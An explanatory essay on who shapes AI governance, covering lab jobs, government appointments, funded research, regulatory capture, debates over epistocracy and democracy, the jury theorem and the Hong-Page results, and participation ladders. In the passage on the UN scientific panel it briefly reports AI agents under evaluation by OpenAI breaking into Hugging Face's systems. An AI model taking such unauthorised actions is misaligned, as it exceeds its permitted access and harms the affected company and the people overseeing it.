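# Who Gets to Shape AI Governance: Company Jobs, Government Appointments, Funded Research and the Case for Wider Access

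## What AI governance is and how people come to influence it

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, company policies and institutions that determine how people build, test, release and use artificial intelligence. It includes a parliament's statute on AI as well as a company's private rule about when to stop training a model. A fairly small number of people write and apply these rules. Most of them got there through a job at a leading AI company, a public appointment, or a research post or fellowship funded by a company or foundation. Critics say these routes shut out people who ought to have a say and tilt policy in the companies' favor. Whether wider access would produce better decisions is a separate, harder question.

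### Where the rules come from

No single body governs AI. Political scientists call the international arrangement a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that deal with the same broad issue, with none ranked above the rest. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) describes many young and partly overlapping arrangements set up by states and non-state actors. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier inventory by Geith and colleagues counted more than a hundred such institutions, concentrated in Europe and only weakly specialised. National agencies, legislatures and AI companies also take part in governing AI.

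The most important companies here are the frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's recent safety steps voluntary and unilateral. In the passage on the delay, he wrote that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend), and that no incident had prompted the decision. StanislavKrym (2026) posted this passage to the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is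 Paused For Six Weeks*.

A government agency can influence the same company from outside. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable. The department lifted the restriction later that month, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans, according to the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*.

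Legislatures work more slowly and bind more people. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems based on the risks they pose. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted to postpone parts of it, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council, where the member states' governments sit, gave final approval at the end of that month, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The rules for "high-risk" systems will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

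The postponement was partly due to standards bodies, technical organisations that few voters could name. They turn a law's general requirements into technical specifications, and a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission asked two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. *AI Act*, an implementation timeline by the European Parliament's research service, lists the missing standards among the official reasons for the delay.

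International panels can choose where to direct attention, but they have no power to order anything. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 expert members. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) described the panel's purpose as giving governments a shared base of evidence. For its first thematic brief, the panel chose an incident of summer 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The panel released an unedited version of the brief while world leaders were gathering in New York, according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

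### The three main routes

People who work at frontier labs are close to decisions that outsiders often learn about only afterwards. Nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models released in 2024 came from industry, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited by Kim (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*. Kim argues that governments had little part in building the technology and also have trouble seeing where it is going. The labs' voluntary safety commitments give these jobs more influence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the commitments circular because the labs define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standard, and revise it without consulting anyone outside. An employee in the relevant post may therefore design a safety test, interpret its result, or argue against a release. By Amodei's account, even the choice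 of employer has some influence. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he reports that rivals then take much more interest in those practices.

A public appointment gives a person the powers of an office. A president, minister, agency head or international organisation picks someone to run an agency, advise a government or sit on a panel. Lutnick could let Anthropic's models back on the market because he was Commerce Secretary, regardless of his knowledge of AI. Appointees can also lose their powers for political reasons. CAISSI, the US government's AI testing center, got a new director in April 2026 who lost the post within days, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported. Lutnick also invited two White House officials to help manage the center, according to a report relayed by Reuters' *US AI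 testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A government can offer its experts seats on an international body only if its state is a member. Guey and colleagues compared fifteen international instruments and institutions and found that several Western-led ones admit only states with certain shared values, while the UN's are open to all.

People also move between the labs and the government posts that oversee them, a pattern known as the revolving door. This can bring an agency technical knowledge it lacks, but it can also give officials a reason to go easy on a company they hope to work for later.

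People in research posts or fellowships funded by a company or foundation usually influence decisions indirectly, by publishing studies or briefing officials. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) sent questionnaires to twelve decision-makers in North America and Europe. One was a policy specialist at an AI research institute whose job was to "generate policy options", but who reported minimal influence even inside the institute. Fellows who work in a government or legislative office while a nonprofit, university or foundation pays their salary are closer to the decisions. The worry about this route is academic capture, which is industry influence over what researchers study and conclude, through money, data, computing power or jobs.

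### The open routes, and five questions to ask of any route

Other routes begin with an open invitation. Public comment is the oldest of these in the United States. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency making a rule generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone and consider them before it issues the final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) contrasts this with lobbying in Congress, where firms and interest groups spend heavily to gain access.

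In an open call, anyone qualified may apply for a role, and the organisers judge applicants against published criteria. A test of skill selects people by how well they perform a task, such as forecasting events or finding flaws in a model, and can ignore their credentials. A lottery selects ordinary residents at random. A citizens' assembly uses a lottery designed to mirror the population, and its members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample before and after a similar process to see whether opinions change.

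Calling a route "open" describes only who can enter it, not how much influence they gain. A public comment is free to send but may change nothing, while a closed hiring process at a lab may fill a job with real authority over a product. Comparing routes fairly requires asking five questions about each: who chooses the people, by what criteria, who pays them, what they can decide, and who can remove them. Pay and removal matter because people who depend on an organisation for a salary may hesitate to oppose it, even if nobody asks them for a favour. The typical answers are below, though individual programs differ from them, sometimes widely.

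| Route | Who chooses | Criteria | Who pays | What the person can decide | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job at a frontier lab | The company | Skill and fit, as the company judges them | The company | Anything from one test to a whole release, depending on rank | The company |
| Public appointment | President, minister, agency head or international body | Expertise, political trust, or both | Usually the public | Whatever the law gives the office | Usually the appointing authority |
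| Funded research post or fellowship | Funder, host institution, or both | Research record, fit with the program | Company or foundation | What to study and recommend | Host, or funder by not renewing |
| Public comment | Nobody; people choose themselves | Deadline and format | The commenter or an employer | Nothing; the agency must consider the comment | Nobody, though the agency may reject the advice |
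| Open call | The organiser | Published in advance | Varies; some roles are unpaid | Usually advice, sometimes drafting | The organiser |
| Test of skill | Whoever sets and scores the test | Performance | Varies | Depends on the role that a good score leads to | Whoever grants the role |
| Lottery | Chance, within the organiser's quotas | Residence and a match to the population | The organiser | Usually recommendations only | Rarely anyone; the group disbands |

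The routes in the top two rows carry most of the binding power, and in those a single organisation or official typically both chooses and removes people. The open routes mostly produce advice, so opening a route does not by itself change decisions. A government could change this by giving an assembly's recommendations legal force or filling a powerful post by open call.

### Access, influence and capture

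Access is the chance to be heard or chosen, and influence is a change in a decision that results. Access often doesn't lead to influence. Many of the decision-makers who answered Mackenzie and colleagues were fairly easy to reach, but few dealt regularly with outside interest groups. One of them, a senator, welcomed such groups but checked their claims independently and asked them who disagreed. If a group had kept quiet about a major objection, he discounted its view. Only twelve people answered, far too few to generalise from, but the senator's habit shows how someone can get a meeting without changing a decision.

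Larger-scale evidence from federal rulemaking supports the same conclusion. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

Influence is also hard to prove when a decision does go the way somebody wanted. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and OpenAI paused its model training. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff pressure may also have contributed, but the sequence of events alone cannot show whether it did.

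Regulatory capture is a harmful kind of influence. In its classic statement, from 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this passage to large technology companies. Stigler had in mind established firms that use strict rules to keep newcomers out. Later scholars widened the idea to cover rules that are too weak or missing.

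A more exact definition comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, who interviewed AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. It has three parts, and all of them must be present:

- a policy outcome that goes against the public interest;
- industry influence on the policymakers responsible;
- a mechanism through which that influence produced the outcome.

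Influence can reach officials directly, through lobbying and the revolving door, or indirectly, through people they listen to, as in academic capture.

Industry participation alone meets at most the second of these conditions. Companies know things about their systems that regulators need to know, and Wei and colleagues regard some participation as inevitable and desirable. A company that persuades a government to adopt a rule that benefits the public has influenced the government without capturing it. A bad rule that officials devised without industry's help is an ordinary policy failure rather than capture. Tran and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, add that a rule's matching what companies asked for is not enough to show capture, because officials may have reached the same view for their own reasons.

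The first condition is probably the hardest to apply, since people disagree about what the public interest in AI is. For example, the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules gives companies more time to comply. To call it capture, a critic would have to show that the delay leaves the public worse off, that companies pressed for it, and that their pressure changed the result. The official explanation, that the technical standards were not ready, would also have to be false or incomplete. It could be true and the delay could still be capture if industry had itself slowed the standards down.

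## Arguments about whether more people should have a say

Even if companies have captured part of AI policy, a larger and more varied group might not govern AI better. Political philosophers have argued about who should govern since Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule, and most arguments about AI governance are versions of theirs. Some are about fairness, meaning who has a right to take part in a decision, and others are about quality, meaning how often a group gets the answer right. Someone might think wide participation is fair and still expect it to produce worse rules.

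### Speed and secrecy

The simplest arguments for leaving decisions to a small group are practical ones, such as speed. A lab may have to decide within days whether to withdraw a model, and a government may have to act just as fast. The US Commerce Department imposed and lifted its restriction on Anthropic's models within a month. A citizens' assembly would have needed about that long just to choose its members.

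Speed matters less when setting the rules for such decisions. An assembly or legislature can spend a year deciding what should trigger a withdrawal, and an official can then apply the rule in an afternoon. Specialists can also be slow, as the late European standards show.

Secrecy is a harder objection to answer. Suppose a lab's testers find that a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Their full report would help the lab fix the model, but it would also help anyone who wanted to make the virus. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls true information of this kind an information hazard. The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. If each reader independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with ten readers and about 87 percent with 200.

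This is a reason to limit who reads the details, but people can often decide well without them. Under a 1980 statute, an American federal judge may let prosecutors give the defence a summary in place of a classified document. An assembly could similarly learn that a model gives real help with a virus, and how sure the testers are, without seeing the steps. But if the lab writes the summary, it can leave out embarrassing facts as easily as dangerous ones. A few outsiders with security clearance could check the summary against the full document, though that would mean a few more people seeing the details.

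### The claim of the people affected

The most familiar argument for wider access is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. AI seems to strengthen this argument, because a lab in San Francisco can change the working life of a translator in Nairobi who has no vote in California and no shares in the company.

Being affected by a decision can't be enough on its own to justify a say in it, however. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice will affect all four deeply, yet nobody thinks the suitors should vote on it. Robert Goodin, a political theorist more sympathetic to the principle, pointed out that nobody can say whom a decision will affect until they know what the decision is. He concluded that the principle, taken literally, would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything.

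Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have proposed a more workable version, in which a person's power over a decision is proportional to their stake in it. This would give translators more say over translation software than over chip exports. It helps less with the largest risks, because if a model might cause a global catastrophe, everyone's life is at stake and the principle again implies a vote of the whole world.

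The philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) objects to the principle itself in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*. He argues that people have a basic right to govern themselves, but that a vote is also a share of power over others, to which nobody has a basic right. The objection applies at least as well to companies, since an engineer who approves the release of a model also exercises power over strangers.

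### Brennan's case for rule by the knowledgeable

Brennan himself proposes a moderate form of epistocracy, or rule by those who know. He starts with three imaginary juries in criminal trials. One ignores the evidence, another relies on conspiracy theories, and a third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. Most people would agree that a government should not enforce these verdicts, even if one happens to be correct.

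Brennan derives a competence principle from such cases. He argues that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to change their prospects significantly by force, through a decision made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people, or made by anyone in an incompetent or unreasonable way. Each decision must meet this standard separately, so a careless jury's verdict against a defendant is not justified by the care that the court's other juries took.

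Voters, like juries, impose their decisions on other people, and Brennan cites several studies suggesting that voters often decide badly. For example, the economist Bryan Caplan found systematic errors in voters' beliefs about economics, and Andrew Healy found that voters punish incumbents for bad weather. Brennan would therefore require citizens to pass an exam before voting.

In AI governance, his principle seems to favour specialists, since a mistake about a dangerous model could harm millions of people who never accepted the risk. But it also counts against some of the people chosen through closed routes. An agency head who got the post through loyalty and knows little about AI would fail to meet it. So would a well-informed official who made a particular decision carelessly or to please a future employer.

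The practical problem is who would run the exam. Brennan concedes that the party in power might use it to exclude opponents, and that interest groups might fight for control of the agency in charge. He would trust Denmark more than Italy to run one, but thinks Italy needs it more. He also admits that nobody knows how well such a system would work, and suggests trying it first in a single US state. His evidence shows that voters make mistakes, but not that an exam written by real officials would reduce them. The jury comparison is also weaker in practice, because a court can question twelve jurors before a trial far more easily than a state can examine every voter.

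### Estlund's question: what makes you boss?

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political questions have correct answers and that some people know more of those answers than others, but he denies that this knowledge entitles them to power. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", he asked Caplan in a debate published by Cato Unbound (2006). Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. If knowing best were enough, he pointed out, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule everyone else just by finding out whether they were correct.

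Estlund thinks there can be legitimate bosses, as he explained in a later reply on Cato Unbound, but they need some justification other than their own knowledge. He had argued earlier, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), that political power has to rest on grounds that no reasonable person could reject. He tested this on John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. Education probably helps people rule wisely, other things being equal, but educated people could share some further trait that cancels the benefit.

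Mill's defenders could correct for the obvious traits by giving the extra votes to a group of graduates that matches the population in race, class and gender. A doubter could still suspect a bias that nobody has measured. Estlund's example is that educated people might be more sexually frustrated than others and rule like puritans. He argues that a reasonable suspicion, even a mistaken one, leaves the extra votes without a justification that everyone can be expected to accept. He calls this the demographic objection.

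The staff of frontier labs know more about AI than almost anyone, but they also chose to build it, and many own shares in the companies they work for. A reasonable person could suspect that this makes them too relaxed about the risks or too impressed by the power of their own product.

Brennan replies that he needs to show only that incompetent people should not be bosses, which is a weaker claim than that experts should be. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that a voting exam would fail Estlund's test, but points out that voting ages fail it too, since some seventeen-year-olds would vote better than many adults. In his view, an exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, while universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries. Thomas Mulligan goes further, arguing that Estlund's objections would defeat epistocracy, democracy and every other plausible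 system.

*Estlund on Epistocracy*, another critique, agrees that Estlund's argument fails to block every form of expert rule, but gives a different reason for caution, which is that who decides may change which options are available. A mediocre choice from a good set of options can be better than the best choice from a bad set. This seems important for AI, where a company's safety team may choose very well between releasing a model in May or in June, when outsiders would have asked whether to build it at all.

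Supporters of wider access sometimes claim more support from Estlund than he gives. He doesn't defend equal voting power, and he is inclined to accept that legislators, judges and appointed officials should have more power than other people. He also applies the demographic objection to the idea that victims of injustice know best what justice requires, because the experience that gave them insight may also have damaged their judgement in other ways. On his view, people who want seats for affected communities on an AI panel would do better to argue from fairness than from those communities' special wisdom.

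Landa and Pevnick (2019) take a middle position, arguing that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a kind of rule by the able, through mechanisms that avoid Estlund's objections. If they are right, an expert appointed by an elected minister has at least a partial answer to "what makes you boss?" that a lab employee with the same knowledge lacks.

### When a majority gets it right

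Arguments about quality are easier to assess with some mathematics. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published what is now known as the jury theorem. An odd number of people, n, vote on a question that has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person has the same probability p of being right, and their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is then

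P = the sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. If p is above one half (and below 1), a majority of three or more is more reliable than any single member, and P approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, P falls towards zero.

If five independent experts are each right 75 percent of the time, their majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time. The majority vote of 101 independent laypeople who are each right only 55 percent of the time is right about 84 percent of the time. It would take roughly 160 such laypeople to match the five experts, and a group of 1,001 would be right more than 99 percent of the time. But if each layperson is right 45 percent of the time, the group of 101 is right only about 16 percent of the time, and adding people lowers that figure further.

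| Group | Each member is right | How the errors are related | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 experts | 75% | Independent | 90% |
| 5 experts | 75% | Two always vote alike | 84% |
| 5 experts | 75% | Three, four or all five always vote alike | 75% |
| 101 laypeople | 55% | Independent | 84% |
| 101 laypeople | 45% | Independent | 16% |
| 101 laypeople | 55% on average | Shared news coverage misleads them on a quarter of questions | 75% |

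The experts lose their advantage if they stop being independent. If all five always vote alike because they share an employer or a funder, the panel is right 75 percent of the time, the same as a single expert. A bloc of three has the same effect because it always outvotes the other two, so a company that wanted to control the panel would need to employ only three of its members.

Laypeople's errors can be correlated too. Suppose all 101 people follow the same news coverage. On three-quarters of questions the coverage is sound, and each person is right 65 percent of the time. On the rest it is misleading, and each person is right 25 percent of the time. Each person is still right 55 percent of the time on average. But the majority is almost always right when the coverage is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading. The majority is therefore right about 75 percent of the time overall,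 and adding ten thousand more people who follow the same news would not help.

So both competence and independence matter, and the theorem doesn't show how much of either a real group has. If individual accuracy falls from 55 to 45 percent, a fairly reliable crowd becomes one that is nearly always wrong, and nobody knows whether the public would be above or below 50 percent on a question like "is this model safe to release?" Many questions about AI also have more than two answers, or none that everyone would recognise as correct. Brennan notes that most democratic theorists now doubt that results of this kind apply to real elections.

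### Can a diverse group beat the best?

Condorcet's voters differ only in whether they happen to be right. Real people also approach problems differently, so one person may see a way forward where another is stuck. The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page built a computer model of this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They placed 2,000 possible solutions on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver was a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12, which set how many places ahead it looked for a higher value. When one member of a team got stuck, the next took over, until none of them could find a higher value.

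Hong and Page ranked all the solvers by how well they did alone and compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, the top team averaged 92.56 and the random team 94.53. When solvers could look up to 20 places ahead, the scores were 93.52 and 96.08. They explained that the best solvers resembled one another and got stuck in the same places.

They also proved that there are always group sizes at which a randomly drawn team outperforms a team of the individually best solvers. The proof assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, that some solver can improve any solution that isn't the best, and that one solver is the best on average.

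*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, by the mathematician Álvaro Romaniega (2023), gives a small example of when variety helps a team. On a scale of 100, the four possible solutions are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100. Solver A can get from 25 to 50 and from 75 to 100. Solver B can get only from 50 to 75, and solver C only from 25 to 50. If every starting point is equally likely, A ends at 75 on average, and B and C at about 69 each. Two copies of A still average 75, because both get stuck at 50. A and B together always reach 100. A and C together average 75, because C can do nothing that A can't. Variety helps the team only when the new member can solve something the others cannot.

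The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, drew a case for democracy from Hong and Page's results. A group's intelligence, she argued, depends on its members' ability and on their cognitive diversity, meaning the different ways in which they see and tackle problems. The cheapest way to get more diversity is to include more people, even if the average ability drops a little. When a group becomes too large to hold a discussion, it should choose representatives by lottery, because elections tend to select people of a similar kind. (In 2026 Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a global assembly on AI.)

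Landemore's answer to epistocracy therefore differs from Estlund's. Estlund thinks experts may know best and still lack authority, whereas Landemore thinks the whole group knows best on most political questions, partly because nobody can say in advance which expertise a question will need. She borrows the Greek philosopher Protagoras's observation that the Athenian assembly listened only to shipbuilders when it discussed how to build a ship, but let anyone speak when it discussed the general direction of the city. AI governance includes both kinds of question. Specialists are needed to work out how to measure a model's ability to write malware, but everyone should have a say in how much risk a country accepts in exchange for faster medical research.

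Landemore accepts that a majority will amplify a mistake that most of its members share. She thinks the worst cases are unlikely in a free society that tolerates dissent. This may be too hopeful for AI, which most people know mainly through news reports and a few popular products.

Page had written that the result was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true", but the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem was false as stated, because it needed a further assumption that no two solutions have the same value. She argued that the corrected theorem is trivial. Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face of a die. A team chosen at random by rolling the die 50 times will almost certainly include all six. A team chosen by rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the 50 best solvers will almost certainly be 50 copies of the single best one. Unsurprisingly,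 all six together do better than one of them copied 50 times, but employers can't hire multiple copies of the same applicant.

Thompson also reran the simulation and got the same result as Hong and Page, but she credited randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms, rather than diversity. She built teams with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and every one did worse than the median of 200 random teams. If diversity were the cause, she reasoned, the most diverse teams should have done best.

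Several philosophers have answered her. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls her criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, though he values her point about randomness. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends diversity as the explanation and argues that the dispute shows a need for better measures of diversity. Hong and Page had described the identical copies as a by-product of the simplified version they published. In the general version, the best solvers become similar rather than identical.

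Later studies have reproduced the simulation's result, within the limits of its model. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated it on 1,000 random sets of values, and the random team won 97.6 percent of the time. They also report that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones, which answers part of Thompson's case. Wallrich (2022), in *Groups of diverse problem-solvers outperform groups of highest-ability problem-solvers*, also found that diverse groups win "most of the time".

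But Grim and colleagues also found a problem that matters more for AI governance than Thompson's. In the original model every problem is completely random, so the "best" solvers are just lucky and have no advantage on the next problem. A real expert's skill carries over to new problems of the same type. When the researchers made neighbouring solutions similar in value, skill began to carry over, and teams of experts typically beat the more diverse teams.

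Romaniega adds that the theorem assumes everyone agrees about which solutions are better, which is seldom true in politics, and concludes that, properly read, it would support a version of epistocracy. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) notes how heavily Landemore's argument depends on Hong and Page. But Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics have been wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) probably take the most sensible view, in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*. They think diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when.

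The value of a wider group seems to depend on the type of task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) reviews earlier work and reports that diversity tends to matter more than individual ability in estimating a quantity, while the reverse tends to be true in hard technical or mathematical problems. *The more the merrier?* (2018) found that large groups may do worse on complex problems when it is hard to demonstrate that an answer is right. Many questions in AI policy are like that, so a wider group would need a good way to recognise the best idea as well as someone who thinks of it.

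### Why organised interests tend to win

The argument so far has assumed that everyone involved is trying to find the right answer, but Stigler's theory of regulatory capture assumes that they are pursuing their own interests. A government can do things for an industry that the industry can't do for itself: pay it subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and fix prices. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry that wants favourable rules can supply both. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline to start since it was created in 1938.

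In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why the public rarely out-lobbies industry. A rule might earn five companies 20 million dollars each and cost 100 million people three dollars each. The public would lose three times as much as the companies gained, but each company would have good reason to hire a lobbyist, while no member of the public would have reason to spend an evening opposing the rule to save three dollars. Even people who care will be tempted to let others do the work, since they will benefit from a victory whether or not they helped. Olson called large groups with a shared but unorganised interest "latent", and thought they would usually stay unorganised unless someone forced members to contribute or offered them a separate benefit for joining.

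The R Street Institute, a pro-market American think tank, applies these ideas to AI. It adds Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that gained from bans on selling alcohol. Bootleggers profited from the bans, and Baptists supported them on principle. R Street compares large AI companies to the bootleggers and sincere AI safety advocates to the Baptists. In this account, strict rules would satisfy the advocates and burden the companies' smaller rivals. Founders of companies that don't exist yet are a latent group in Olson's sense and have nobody to speak for them.

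This is a possible motive, which is weak evidence about any particular rule. Large companies can also profit from having no rules, and Olson's logic explains lobbying for weak regulation just as well as for strict regulation. Organised interests also sometimes lose. The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed to American laws on car safety and clean air, which imposed costs on powerful industries to benefit a scattered public. He credited policy entrepreneurs, the politicians and campaigners who made careers by taking up the cause.

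Olson's logic still applies when a process is opened to more people. A useful public comment takes days to write, and a company can pay someone to write it. An unpaid advisory role suits people whose employers give them the time. If people are chosen by a test of skill, organised groups have a reason to try to influence the questions. Besides companies, these groups include professional associations and well-funded safety nonprofits, which are also small and strongly motivated compared with the public.

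An advantage of choosing members by lottery is that nobody can organise to get into a random sample. The organiser can also pay members for their time. But someone still has to choose the briefing papers and expert witnesses, so lobbyists are likely to try to influence those choices instead.

### Participation without power

Access can also fail when the participants are sincere and the process is fair, because the people in charge can ignore what they hear. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American federal programs for poor neighbourhoods, described this in 1969 as a ladder with eight rungs:

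1. Manipulation: officials put citizens on a powerless committee to win support for a plan.
2. Therapy: officials treat people's objections as a condition to cure.
3. Informing: officials explain the plan and give people no way to respond.
4. Consultation: officials ask for opinions and promise nothing.
5. Placation: a few hand-picked citizens get seats, but officials can outvote or overrule them.
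6. Partnership: citizens and officials share decisions under rules they have agreed.
7. Delegated power: citizens hold a majority of the seats, or a veto.
8. Citizen control: citizens run the program themselves.

Arnstein regarded the bottom two rungs of her ladder as non-participation, the next three as tokenism, and only the top three as real power. Public comment on an AI rule is consultation, the fourth rung. A citizens' assembly is usually on the fourth or fifth rung too if a minister can ignore its report, however carefully the organisers brief its members.

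Arnstein objected that token participation wastes people's time and lets officials say they considered every side when only some sides benefit. If a lab has already fixed its release date, a month of public consultation can make the decision look more legitimate without changing it. People who took part may also find it harder to object later.

*Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) extends this worry to critics of AI companies. It describes the debates over what AI is, whether it is safe and how to regulate it as "decoys" that create an illusion of accountability. While critics argue about the details of models, the paper argues, the companies and their financiers keep gaining control of money, data centers and energy. On this view, even hostile experts help the industry by accepting its choice of subject. The argument is probably partly right,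 but it is hard to test. If both joining a debate about AI safety and attacking it count as help for the industry, it is unclear what evidence could count against the claim.

The middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder can also be defended, because an official who keeps the final decision can still learn from a consultation. In the federal rules that Love studied, the text changed in about a third of the cases where an agency cited a comment. The higher rungs also have drawbacks. Arnstein acknowledged several complaints about citizen control, including that it was less efficient and that opportunists could exploit it.

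Arnstein's ladder also does not specify which citizens hold the power. One contributor to *The Contours of Participatory Democracy in the 21st Century* objects that new citizen panels may only create "new shortcuts with new types of actors". An assembly of a hundred people with a veto over AI releases would rank near the top of the ladder, even though everyone else would have no more control than before.

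### What each side predicts

Both sides make claims about what happens when more people take part, and evidence can support or undermine those claims. It can't settle whether affected people have a right to a say, or whether knowledge confers authority. Some findings could weaken both sides' arguments. If experts with the same funder make the same mistakes, and laypeople follow whoever briefed them, then neither a closed panel of experts nor an assembly of laypeople deserves much confidence.

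| Question | Supporters of a small circle expect | Supporters of wider access expect |
|---|---|---|
| Who does better on technical questions? | Panels chosen for skill, even against larger mixed groups | Mixed groups, because they catch faults that specialists miss |
| Do experts with the same employer or funder err together? | No more than other experts with similar training | Yes, and adding outsiders reduces the shared errors |
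| How do laypeople judge after a briefing? | Close to chance, or as their briefers would like | Clearly better than chance, with errors that vary from person to person |
| What does a wider circle cost? | More leaks and later decisions | Little, if members see summaries and set rules in advance |
| Who gains most from an open process? | Organised groups with staff to spare | People without lobbyists, if organisers pay members or draw lots |
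| Do the resulting decisions change? | Seldom, or for the worse | Yes, and for the better, if officials must act on the result or answer it publicly |

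## What employees of frontier labs decide

Few people at a frontier lab decide whether to train or release a model. Other employees can supply evidence for the decision, write the policy that governs it, lobby on laws that affect it, or threaten to leave if they think the decision is wrong.

### Four kinds of job

Executives control spending. Training one model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and no engineer can spend that without their approval. A board can dismiss the chief executive, but the dismissal may not last. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within a week.

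Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it set up in 2023 to select some of its directors. In *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, Tangermann (2026) writes that the trust can still delay or stop a model's release now that the company has sold shares to the public. He also relays interviews from The Verge in which Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said the trustees had no authority over day-to-day decisions, and a former employee did not believe the trust had "any meaningful power".

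Safety and policy-writing staff design the tests and draft the rules about which results call for stronger safeguards, but their role is mostly advisory. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject them. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and one designated officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Advisers can still have a lot of influence. For example, someone who decides how much help with making a virus counts as dangerous has largely determined whether a test result will call for stronger safeguards before an executive sees it.

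Government-affairs staff deal with legislators and officials. OpenAI's team grew from three people at the start of 2023 to 35 by mid-2024, according to the Financial Times. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* describes three later hires for work on state policy:

- Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, came from Amazon to cover the Northeast.
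- Caulder Harvill-Childs, who had worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House, came from Meta to cover the Southeast.
- Thomas MacLellan, who had worked for several security companies and the National Governors Association, took on state cyber defence.

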